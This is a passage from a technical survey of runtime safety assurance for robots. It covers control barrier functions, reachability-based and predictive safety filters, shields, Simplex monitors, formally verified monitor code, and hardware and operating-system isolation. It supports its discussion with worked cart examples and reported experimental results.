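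A large α also leaves less room for delays, because the proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. Suppose the filter updates the command every 0.1 seconds and α is 20. When the cart is 1.1 metres from the wall, the filter still permits cruising. By the next update, the cart is 0.9 metres away and will hit the wall at 0.63 metres per second even under full braking.

### Robots that do not follow the model exactly

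Filters for arms and humanoids often correct velocities instead of accelerations and rely on a lower-level controller to make the motors follow. For a cart that takes speed commands, h = d is then a valid choice, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. A cart moving exactly at this limit must decelerate at α²d. With α = 2 and d = 1 metre, that is 4 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver.

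*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter in simulation on a point that moves between two walls. The walls were 2 units apart and the acceleration limit was 1, so α²d stays within the limit everywhere only if α is below about 0.71. The simulation rewarded the controller for moving towards targets beyond the walls. With α = 0.5, 99.95% of runs from recoverable starting states were safe, but with α = 3 none were. A barrier function based on the true braking distance kept every run safe, and its controller scored within 0.02% of the theoretical best.

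In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) add a reserve to allow for such errors. For the cart with speed commands, their condition would be

v ≤ αd − 1/ε.

If ε is 10, the cart can approach the wall up to 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded without hitting it. The team tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, with a filter that runs 2,000 times a second. In simulation, they made the robot's links 20% heavier than in the filter's model and commanded movements that would make the robot's hand hit its torso. With an ordinary control barrier function, about half of the collisions still happened, whatever the value of α.

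With the reserve at ε = 10, no collisions occurred for α up to 30. When α was 35 or higher, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned. The real robot weighed 102 kilograms, and its model 96. The robot balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 centimetres of its shoulder.

### Computing the largest safe set

Most robots have no simple formula for the margin like the cart's, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the margin numerically. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from breaking a rule in state x, and let V(x) be the smallest value ℓ will ever reach if the best possible controller takes over at x. For the cart, ℓ is d and the best controller brakes fully, so V is d − v²/(2a), the same margin as before.

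In discrete time, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)},

where x⁺ is the next state. A program can start with V = ℓ on a grid of states and apply the formula until the values stop changing. To allow for disturbances, it uses the worst permitted disturbance at each step. Apart from grid errors, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, so the filter has no reason to intervene early.

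A grid with 100 points per variable needs a trillion points for a system with six variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

The simplest such filter passes the controller's commands through unchanged until V is about to reach zero, then applies the safest command. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes this intervention as abrupt. It can also cause chattering, in which control switches between the filter and the controller many times a second because the controller pushes towards the boundary as soon as it regains control. V meets the conditions for a discrete-time barrier function, so a filter can instead use it to correct commands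 gradually.

### Keeping an escape plan

A predictive filter plans a sequence of commands at each step. The first command must be as close as possible to u_des, and the others must bring the plant safely to a state where it can remain, such as at rest. The filter applies the first command and stores the rest. If the solver then fails or misses its deadline, the filter follows the stored plan.

Black-Box Simplex also stores an escape plan, but it can only accept or reject the proposed command. In the earlier example, the cart was 1.1 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and the controller proposed to cruise for another 0.1 seconds. Black-Box Simplex rejected this and braked fully, at 2 metres per second squared. A predictive filter would brake at about 0.98 metres per second squared for that step, because full braking afterwards would still stop the cart at the wall.

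Oh and colleagues built a related filter for a simulated car with more than 40 observation variables. The filter simulates the proposed command followed by a learned fallback controller, and accepts the command only if the car stops safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of V to evaluate commands, allowed some violations. The simulated stop makes the first filter provably safe even though the fallback is a neural network, if the simulator predicts the motion correctly. On a real robot, engineers would have to bound the simulator's error.

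### Shields for discrete decisions

Some controllers choose from a short list of decisions, such as "change lane" or "slow down". A shield blocks unsafe decisions. Many authors call any runtime assurance during training a shield, but in the narrower sense a shield is built from a finite model of the plant.

Suppose the cart's track consists of cells and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the planner chooses "slower", "same" or "faster", which changes the speed by at most one before the cart moves. A program first removes every state from which all decisions cause an immediate crash. In these states, the cart has speed 3 and at most one free cell ahead, or speed 2 and no free cells ahead.

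It then removes any state from which every decision leads to a crash or to a removed state. At speed 3 with two free cells, even "slower" uses up both cells and leaves the cart moving at speed 2, so this state is removed too. The next pass removes nothing, and the remaining states are safe. The shield stores the decisions that keep the cart in these safe states. At speed 3 with three free cells, for example, it permits only "slower". The proof covers the real cart only if the finite model includes every cell the cart could reach in each step.

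*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts a fixed number of steps ahead and rejects any high-level driving command that would cause a collision or make it impossible to finish the route. In 108 simulated drives with faulty commands, the monitor raised the rate of completed missions from 44% to 73%, while a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety left it at 44%. Because the prediction stops after a fixed number of steps, this check lacks the guarantee that the shield provides by repeatedly removing states.

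### Requirements and failures

| Method | Needed in advance | Computed at each step | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Model, function h, proof that a permitted command always satisfies the condition | The closest command that satisfies one inequality per constraint | Conflicting constraints, model error, jitter, deadlock |
| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | Model, limits on disturbances, V for every state | A lookup and, if necessary, a safe command | Too many variables, model error, chattering |
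| Predictive filter | Model, a state where the plant can remain, a first escape plan | A complete plan | Late solver, model error that invalidates the stored plan |
| Shield | Finite model, list of safe decisions for each state | A lookup | Model that leaves out possible movements, deadlock |

Constraints can conflict even when each has a valid barrier function. Suppose a forklift follows close behind the cart. The cart must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder to avoid the wall, but at no more than 0.5 to avoid being hit by the forklift. No command satisfies both constraints, so the engineer has to prove that such states cannot arise. Lee and colleagues saw no conflicts on TOCABI, whose many joints usually offer another way to move. For simpler robots, they suggest letting the solver violate a constraint slightly, but the safety guarantee may then no longer hold.

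In a deadlock, the robot is safe but makes no progress. For example, a robot's goal may lie directly behind a round pillar. The controller outputs a command to drive straight ahead, and the closest safe command reduces the forward speed without adding sideways movement. The robot therefore creeps towards the pillar and stays in front of it.

### Filters on robot arms

Safety filters suit vision-language-action models because these models are far too large to verify. The filter usually represents parts of the arm and the obstacle as ellipsoids and uses the gap between them as h. If the command u has a linear effect on the motion, the safety condition is a linear inequality in u. The filter then solves a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

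*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on a Franka Panda arm with two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, always with an obstacle on the direct path. Without a filter, it hit the obstacle in every run. The table shows how often the arm finished the task without a collision, in 20 runs per entry.

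| Training demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in the 240 filtered runs, so the collision rate under these conditions is probably below about 1.2%. But it pushed the arm into positions that were not in the original demonstrations, and the model trained on them rarely recovered. The π0.5 model closed the drawer in 45% of unfiltered runs, always after a collision, but in only 5% of filtered runs. Training on the same amount of data from varied demonstrations solved much of this problem.

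This filter protected only the end of the arm. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. Its h is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. The computer finds h by solving Poisson's equation on a grid built from camera and laser measurements. In 1,600 simulated episodes, π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1% of the time without a filter, 73.0% with an earlier filter for the end of the arm and 91.2% with the new one.

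The whole-arm filter avoided more collisions than the earlier filter, but it did not help the arm finish more tasks safely. The arm completed the task without a collision in 52.1% of episodes with the whole-arm filter and 54.4% with the earlier one, a difference within the margin of error. Some episodes failed because the arm needed a longer detour than the model had planned.

On a real Franka FR3 arm, the filter ran 150 times a second and used a new h 40 times a second. The arm moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the arm avoids collisions if the sensors never underestimate an obstacle and the motors follow the commanded velocities closely enough. A very fast obstacle can still hit the arm, because avoiding it might require more speed than the arm has.

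Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm of a small SO-101 arm. With the filter, the number of runs in which the arm touched a hazard fell from 11 of 16 to 3, and the number in which it finished the task fell from 13 to 11. In simulations with stationary hazards, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

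The proof of Agarwal's barrier condition assumes a fixed hazard, exact measurements and continuous correction, but the real system meets none of these assumptions. If the solver finds no safe command, the software sends the model's original command to the motors, so the filter offers no protection in the most dangerous cases. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

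### Learned filters on legged robots

Legged robots have too many variables for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, so researchers often train a neural network to estimate V. The network usually takes a state and a command and predicts the worst harm that would occur if the robot executed the command and then acted as safely as possible. The filter accepts the command if the predicted harm is low enough. An error in the network can make an unsafe command look safe, so the filter doesn't guarantee safety unless someone separately verifies the network.

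FAITH, a learned filter by Zhang and colleagues, controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. A second network outputs the corrected command directly, so the filter doesn't have to search for one at every step. Training penalises this network both for changing the command and for predicted harm, so if no command is safe, it should output one with little predicted harm. In this test, "safe" means that no part of the robot enters an area reserved for a person, even if the robot has to fall to stay out.

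In 4,096 simulated walks, the FAITH filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward. A simple barrier function for the robot's horizontal velocity did almost as well, with 99.71% safe runs and nearly the same reward. When the team pushed the robot, 85.45% of runs were safe with FAITH and 84.52% with the most cautious version of the simple function, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's clearest advantage was in the runs where every method failed. In those runs, the robot entered the protected area about 40% less deeply than without a filter and about 7% less deeply than with the best simple function.

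The real G1 robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected area after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues give no failure rates for these tests.

Learned filters can also be sensitive to details of their training. With the point between two walls, FAITH was safe in every run from a recoverable state. When the team reduced the maximum penalty for predicted harm to a quarter of its normal value, only 0.01% of such runs were safe. Engineers would probably notice a failure this large in testing, but a subtler error could go unnoticed until the robot reached an unusual state.

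*Winning a Won Game* (2026) deals with deadlock on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to cross a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only prevented failures rarely let the robot complete the jump. Another filter also required it to reach the far side, but the robot could still fall on landing. The most successful filter kept the robot able to cross, land and remain safe afterwards. It changed an ordinary walking controller's commands enough to produce the jump, in simulation and on the real robot.

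### Training with the filter active

A controller trained without a filter may keep proposing commands that the filter has to change. Engineers can avoid this by training the controller with the filter in place, so that it learns what happens after a correction. This need not reduce performance, as Oh and colleagues prove for a perfect filter, which leaves every safe command unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. With such a filter, the robot can do everything a safe controller could do, so the best controller trained through the filter performs as well as the best safe controller.

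The theorem requires a filter based on the largest safe set and training that finds the best controller. A more cautious filter blocks some safe behaviour, which training cannot recover. Training with an imperfect filter has still brought large benefits in experiments. On a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues' controller scored 19.2 when they trained it with the filter and 9.0 when they added the filter only after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with a predictive filter improved final performance, reduced chattering and required less data.

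Such training can also make the controller dependent on the filter. If the filter changes an unsafe proposal to a safe command, the controller receives the reward for the safe command, so it has no incentive to learn to propose that command itself. This happened with some of Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers also learned how long to wait between commands. Those trained with a runtime-assurance shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer commands per episode because they could rely on the shield while they waited.

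*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) accepts the controller's dependence on its safety filter and always deploys it with the filter used in training. Its controllers learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *CBF-RL* (2025) tries to remove the dependence by also rewarding safe proposals during training. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter. Running without the filter saves computation but gives up the filter's guarantee, so safety depends on the network again.

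Training on varied examples does not replace a filter either. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from their improved π0.5 models, the arm avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

A controller's dependence on the filter matters if the filter fails or an engineer switches it off. This dependence also makes the filter harder to replace, because the controller has learned to work with the old one. Replacing the controller is easier. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new controller through an existing filter, the controller scored 18.5 on the driving task and was safe in every test.

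### Filters compared with switching

A filter can intervene more smoothly than a Simplex monitor, which switches to the backup's full braking at once. With α = 5, if the cart cruises towards the wall, the filter begins to brake at 1.4 metres. The braking reaches about 1.2 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds and 1.8 after half a second.

The difference between a switching filter and a gradual one matters when the robot handles something delicate. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Without a filter, it always spilled them. A switching filter barely let the arm lift or move the bag, while a gradual filter based on the same learned value function prevented spills without interfering with the task.

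A safety filter's corrections are not always smooth, however. Jäger and colleagues note that small changes in the state near the boundary can repeatedly activate and release the filter's constraints, which wears out the motors. A Simplex monitor can avoid this by using separate thresholds for switching to the backup controller and switching back. Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands and gradually give the backup more weight, but a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left round a pillar and the other steers right, an equal mixture drives the robot straight into it.

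Neither filtering nor switching is always more permissive. With a check period of 0.1 seconds, SOTER's rule takes control of a cruising cart at 1.88 metres, much earlier than the filter with α = 5 intervenes. But SOTER accounts for any command the controller could send over two periods, whereas the filter must inspect and correct each command before it reaches the motors. A Simplex monitor that can also inspect each command first, like the one Phan and colleagues use, can wait until 1.2 metres to switch. The look-ahead and the accuracy of the safe set can therefore matter more than the choice between filtering and switching.

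A Simplex system is usually easier to prove safe than a filter. Engineers verify one backup controller and the states it can handle, and the monitor often needs only a simple comparison. For a filter, they must find an h that some command within the motors' limits can always satisfy. Jäger and colleagues call this an open problem for nonlinear plants. The engineers must also show that the constraints never conflict and that the solver finishes on time. However, they do not need a separate backup controller if the filter can always find a safe command.

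Designs can combine correcting commands with switching to a fallback controller. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a safe command near the proposed one for a fixed number of steps, then switches to the fallback if it finds none. The limit on the search keeps the computing time predictable. However, both the safety estimate and the fallback are learned, so a guarantee would require engineers to verify the fallback and the test that accepts each command.

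## From a proved design to running robot software

The safety proofs for Simplex monitors and safety filters assume that a computer evaluates the monitor's condition exactly and on time, and that the result always overrides the unverified controller. On a robot, the monitor is a program that rounds its numbers, often shares a processor with the controller it checks, and sends its decisions over the same message system. For the proof to apply to the robot, engineers have to show that the program computes the right condition, that the unverified controller cannot interfere with it, and that its decisions arrive in time.

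### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Engineers can write the monitor's code by hand, but a reversed inequality or a wrong unit would void the guarantee. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the monitor's condition automatically from the proved model, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

The engineer first describes the robot as a hybrid program, a short text that covers both the decisions and the motion between them. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give the example of a slow robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's speed v never exceeds V, and the model treats stopping as instantaneous. The program repeats two steps any number of times:

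- Control: if d ≥ ΔV, choose any speed from 0 to V. Otherwise, stop. Stopping is always allowed.
- Motion: d shrinks at rate v for at most Δ, the check period.

"Choose any speed" stands for the unverified controller, so the model contains nothing about how that controller works. The safety theorem is

d ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A robot that starts at or before the obstacle never passes it.

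The proof uses the inequality d ≥ v(Δ − t), where t is the time since the last decision. It holds right after a decision, when t is zero, because the robot either has stopped or has at least ΔV of free space. While the robot moves, both sides shrink at rate v, so the inequality stays true. Since t never exceeds Δ, the right-hand side is never negative, so d is never negative either.

ModelPlex then works out which proposed speeds the control step could have produced. It replaces each part of the program with an ordinary formula, so that a choice between two actions becomes an "or" and a test becomes a condition. For a proposed speed v⁺, the main part of the result is

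(d ≥ ΔV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

KeYmaera X proves each replacement correct, so the formula comes with a proof that it accepts only speeds the model allows. For a more realistic robot that avoids obstacles, the safety proof took 3,350 steps, but the monitor contains only 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The prover generated the monitor in 23 seconds. A processor running 100 million operations a second would need about a microsecond to evaluate it.

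### Checking the physics as well

ModelPlex also generates a check on the robot's motion, because a correct command does not guarantee safety if the robot moves differently from the model. Bohrer and colleagues check the inequality that the proof relies on rather than the exact predicted distance, because imperfect sensors would make an exact comparison fail constantly.

Suppose the robot drives at 25 centimetres per second, Δ is 0.22 seconds and the last reading was 20 centimetres. After 0.2 seconds, the model predicts 15 centimetres, but the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 centimetres. A reading of 3 centimetres would pass, although something has clearly moved. The robot would then have to stop, because it may drive only when it has at least 5.5 centimetres of free space.

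Such a check detects a problem only after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a controller that ran every two seconds. A disturbance added extra water just after one check, and the monitor detected it at the next. The tank avoided overflowing only because the disturbance was small.

To guarantee safety, the engineer has to set a limit on how far reality can differ from the model and include that limit in the check. For example, if the corridor robot might move up to 10% faster than commanded, it would need 6.05 centimetres of free space instead of 5.5. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no monitor can guarantee safety if the difference has no limit.

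### From the formula to machine code

ModelPlex generates conditions that use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The approach in *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, as summarised in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), therefore needs another step before a robot can run these conditions. Bohrer and colleagues' tool, VeriPhy, provides that step.

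VeriPhy represents each number by a lower and an upper limit, both 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the distance is between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres and the threshold is 5.5, the result is unknown, and the program stops the robot as if the check had failed. Rounding can therefore reduce performance but cannot make an unsafe command pass the check. The effect on performance was small for the test robot, which measured distance in micrometres. Its longest distance, 75 centimetres, needed only 20 of the 32 bits.

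The remaining steps use several theorem provers. KeYmaera X exports its safety proof, and a separately verified program rechecks it, which took 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the integer limits always contain the real values. The CakeML compiler then translates the monitor into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Together, these proofs show that the robot is in a safe state as long as the monitor reports no violation of the model.

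The chain still depends on parts that nobody has proved correct. They include the core code of two provers (about 12,000 lines in all), a hand-written file reader and the solver that handles arithmetic. Engineers also have to trust the drivers for the sensors and motors. A driver that returned an old distance reading would break the guarantee without contradicting any of the proofs.

*HyPLC* (Garcia, 2019) describes a translation from hybrid programs to code for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run much factory machinery. The translation also works in reverse, so engineers can turn existing control code into a hybrid program, add a model of the machine and verify the two together.

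### Tests with ground robots

Bohrer and colleagues ran the generated monitor on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. One test controller was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor commanded a stop about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 centimetres from it.

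Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the robot read its distance sensor through a slow Python driver. This delay matters far more than the time needed to evaluate the formula. If the whole cycle took 20 milliseconds, the robot could drive until its distance from the obstacle was half a centimetre plus its stopping margin.

The robot matched the model only approximately. It needed about 2.5 centimetres to stop, so the team subtracted this from the measured distance. The sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres and detected an obstacle in about 94% of readings, but the proof treats every reading as exact.

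The team later moved to a car that accelerates and follows curves. In Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, the car must stay close to a planned path and obey a speed limit at each waypoint. On a straight path, the monitor accepts a proposed acceleration u if

vΔ + ½uΔ² + ((v + uΔ)² − w²)/(2a) + r ≤ d,

where d is now the distance to the waypoint, w is the speed limit there, a is the strongest braking and r is the permitted distance from the path. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check. The third is the distance needed to slow down afterwards. This condition applies when the car would otherwise exceed the limit.

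The cart from the earlier examples moves at 2 metres per second, with Δ = 0.1 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared. If it must slow to 0.2 metres per second, it may accelerate fully only with at least 1.41 metres plus r to go. Apart from r, this is almost the 1.42 metres that Phan and colleagues' one-step check requires for a full stop.

The team proved that the car obeys the limits and can always reach its waypoint, so the monitor never causes it to get stuck. The two proofs needed 279 and 589 manual interactions, but engineers can reuse them for other vehicles by changing the values of Δ, a and r.

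The experiments used the car simulator AirSim, with r = 1 metre. The table compares amateur human drivers with two versions of a steering controller. A motion failure means the car no longer moved as the model allows.

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Rejected commands | Motion failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Slower controller | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Faster controller | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
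| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Slower controller | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Faster controller | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves | Slower controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide curves | Faster controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never broke a safety rule, but on the wide curves the controllers' motion failed the check about two-thirds of the time, so the proof does little to explain why those drives were safe. When the check fails, the software brakes, but the full guarantee no longer holds. A more accurate model would reduce these failures but make the proof harder. The guarantee also assumes perfect sensing and a planner that supplies safe waypoints. The team had not yet tested this monitor on a real vehicle.

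### Protecting memory and processor time

A correct monitor cannot guarantee safety if the software around it can corrupt its data or stop it from running. The guarantee also requires what engineers call freedom from interference, which means that no fault in the unverified software can change the monitor's results, delay them too long or keep them from reaching the motors.

VeriPhy assumes part of this property. Its monitor calls the unverified controller as a function and waits for it to return. If the two share memory, a programming error in the controller could overwrite the stored distance. If the controller never returns, the monitor never reaches its next check.

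Separate processes solve the memory problem in principle, because the processor blocks one process from writing to another's memory. But the operating system sets up this protection, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, any of which could contain a fault. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 10,000 lines, and its developers have proved that the code matches a specification in which a program can write only to memory it has permission to use. On seL4, an engineer could run Linux and the unverified controller in one partition and the monitor in another.

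The permissions must cover devices too, because cameras, network cards and graphics processors can write to memory without going through the main processor. Engineers must either restrict these writes with a hardware unit or trust the devices and their drivers. Boeing engineers who were not specialists in formal methods have retrofitted existing systems with this kind of separation, although the tools do not yet prove that a whole system is secure.

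Memory isolation doesn't guarantee processor time. A controller in an endless loop could keep the monitor from running unless the scheduler gives the monitor priority or a reserved time slot. Even then, the monitor can get stuck if it needs a resource that the controller holds, so the two should not share locks.

*Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, uses a small verified hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to protect both memory and timing. Linux and the unverified controller run in a virtual machine. A trusted program in protected memory checks each command the controller proposes. Because this check cannot start until the controller proposes a command, the hypervisor also sets a timer. If no approved command arrives in time, the hypervisor sends a default one, such as "hover" for a drone.

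Suppose the cart's control period is 100 milliseconds and its default command is full braking, which takes 1 millisecond to issue. Two other trusted tasks take 2 milliseconds each, one with higher priority and one with lower. Trusted tasks do not interrupt each other, so in the worst case the braking task waits for both and finishes 5 milliseconds after the timer goes off. The timer must therefore go off no later than 95 milliseconds into the period.

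The design also requires exactly one command per period, based on that period's sensor readings. Otherwise a command to cruise that was safe when the controller proposed it could reach the motors late, after the cart had moved closer to the wall. De Niz and colleagues implemented the system on a Raspberry Pi 3 and used it on a drone. In a demonstration, the drone kept hovering after the operating system's kernel crashed.

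The default command must be safe in every state the monitor permits. Full braking works for the cart, but a walking robot may have no such command, because freezing its joints in mid-step could make it fall.

### Shared caches and graphics processors

The timing analysis by de Niz and colleagues covers a computer with one processor core. Most robot computers have several cores, which share a cache and the connection to main memory. A monitor on its own core can still slow down when a neural network on another core pushes the monitor's data out of the cache.

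Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 values in each check, and each read takes an extra 100 nanoseconds when the value has left the cache. If all the values have left the cache, the check takes an extra millisecond, although the monitor's code has not changed. A memory barrier cannot prevent this, and seL4's correctness proof does not bound such delays.

Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the monitor and limit memory traffic from the other cores. They can also keep the monitor's code and data in a small private memory. A simple monitor makes this easier. The cart's braking check needs only a distance, a speed and a few constants, whereas a monitor that simulates a complete escape plan may need much more data.

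Graphics processors cause a similar problem because they often finish a batch of work before starting an urgent job. If the controller's neural network occupies the graphics processor for a quarter of a second, a monitor that needs it every 0.1 seconds will miss at least two checks. The safest arrangement is to run the monitor entirely on a conventional processor. But if the monitor's distance reading comes from a neural network that processes camera images on the graphics processor, that reading will still be delayed. On many robot computers, the graphics processor also shares main memory with the other processors, so it can slow the monitor down even when the monitor does not use it.

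### Controlling the path to the motors

Isolating the unverified controller inside the computer does not help if it can bypass the monitor when it sends commands. In ROS, any node can normally publish to any topic, including the one that carries motor commands.

Suppose the cart's unverified controller publishes "cruise" every 10 milliseconds and its backup publishes "brake" every 60, as the two flight controllers in SOTER are timed. The monitor has switched to the backup, but the unverified controller keeps publishing straight to the motor topic. If the motor driver follows the latest message, each braking command lasts at most 10 milliseconds before the next "cruise" replaces it. The cart brakes for no more than a sixth of the time, so stopping from 2 metres per second takes at least 6 metres instead of 1.

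SOTER prevents this with a switch for each controller's output. Desai and colleagues store these switches in a data structure that all the monitors in the program share. When a monitor turns off a controller's output, the controller keeps running, but SOTER no longer passes on its messages. This works only for controllers that publish through SOTER. An unverified controller that shares memory with the switches could also turn its own output back on through a programming error.

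In a safer layout, the unverified controller publishes proposed commands to a separate topic, and only the monitor can publish to the motor topic. ROS 2's optional security features can enforce these permissions. Engineers have to protect the monitor's inputs in the same way, because a program that can publish false positions can make the monitor approve a dangerous command. The permissions depend on the message software and the operating system, so a fault in either could let a program bypass them.

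*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) adapted SOTER to ordinary ROS robots. Engineers write the robot's decision logic in P, a language for programs that exchange messages, and a compiler turns it into a ROS program. The monitors' checks, the backups and the unverified controllers are C++ functions that this program calls. Engineers can therefore replace a controller without rewriting the decision logic, but P does not isolate these functions from one another.

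Before each movement, the program calls the monitor to choose a controller. The monitor looks ahead by a set number of waypoints, whereas the original SOTER looks ahead by a fixed time. Two waypoints may be one second apart or ten, so the original timing proof does not apply directly. In a simulation of a drone in a walled area, the drone stayed farther from the walls when the monitor looked two waypoints ahead instead of one.

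Another test used two TurtleBot3 robots with separate checks for collisions, low battery and leaving the permitted area. When several checks failed at once, the robots dealt with collisions first and the battery last, an order that engineers had to choose by hand. *ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) later generalised the approach to modules with several backups and several unverified controllers.

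### Moving the monitor to separate hardware

Running the monitor on a separate computer removes many of these problems. Stanley Bak and colleagues proposed this in 2009 as System-Level Simplex. The unverified controller runs on an ordinary processor and operating system, while the monitor and backup run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with configurable circuits. In tests with an inverted pendulum, the system tolerated deliberate faults in the controller and the operating system.

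This separation helps only if the safety computer has direct control of the motors. If its brake command has to pass through the main computer, a crash there can block the command. Likewise, a monitor that gets the cart's position from the main computer depends on the software it is meant to guard against.

Many industrial vehicles have a simpler version of this design. A safety-rated laser scanner connects directly to a safety controller, which can cut power to the motors if someone comes too close. No message from the navigation software can restore the power. Cutting power suits a cart with brakes that engage when the power fails, but it would make a drone fall.

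Some chips contain both computers. NVIDIA's Orin, used in robots and vehicles, includes a "safety island" with its own small processors, memory and clock. Pairs of processor cores can run the same program in step while the hardware compares their results. This detects a hardware fault in one core, but both cores will make the same mistake if the program is wrong. The island also shares a chip with the main processors, so engineers have to consider faults that could affect both, such as overheating.

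Separate hardware adds communication delay. If messages between the two computers take an extra 5 milliseconds, SOTER's rule requires the cart to switch at 1.91 metres instead of 1.88. This 3-centimetre difference is small enough to accept in exchange for removing competition over processor time.

### Allowing for missed checks

SOTER's rule assumes that no check or backup runs late. An ordinary operating system does not guarantee this, as the crashes in SOTER's long simulation showed.

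One remedy is to look further ahead. The earlier formula for the cart's switching gap is d = v²/(2a) + 2vh + ah², where h is the look-ahead. If the monitor may miss k checks in a row, h becomes (k + 2)Δ. At 2 metres per second with Δ = 0.1 seconds, allowing for one missed check increases h from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and the gap from 1.88 metres to 1 + 1.2 + 0.18 = 2.38 metres. If the engineers keep the old gap and the monitor misses a check while the controller accelerates, the cart hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

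| Missed checks in a row | Gap with Δ = 0.1 s | Gap with Δ = 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 m | 1.42 m |
| 1 | 2.38 m | 1.65 m |
| 2 | 2.92 m | 1.88 m |

If the monitor checks twice as often, the cart can tolerate two missed checks with the same gap that the slower monitor needs when it misses none. This works only if the missed checks are brief and independent of the check period. If another program blocks the processor for 0.2 seconds, the faster monitor misses about twice as many checks.

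A watchdog can make the larger gap unnecessary. It is an independent timer, preferably in the motor controller, that applies the brakes if the monitor's regular message does not arrive. With the original gap of 1.88 metres, the proof allows the cart 0.2 seconds of the worst possible commands before braking begins. A watchdog that waits 0.12 seconds after the last message acts early enough if it and the brakes together take less than 0.08 seconds to respond.

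The monitor should send a message to the watchdog after each completed check, including the time of the sensor reading it used. A message that shows only that the monitor's program is still running does not prove that it has checked a fresh reading. The program could keep approving commands based on a distance it measured several cycles ago.

Tests can reveal some timing errors before the robot moves. Desai and colleagues built a tool that runs SOTER's programs in the different orders possible, using simple substitutes for the unverified controllers. *From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) adds runtime monitoring to code generated from a verified timing model. In an industrial case study, this approach detected and contained delays caused by older components.

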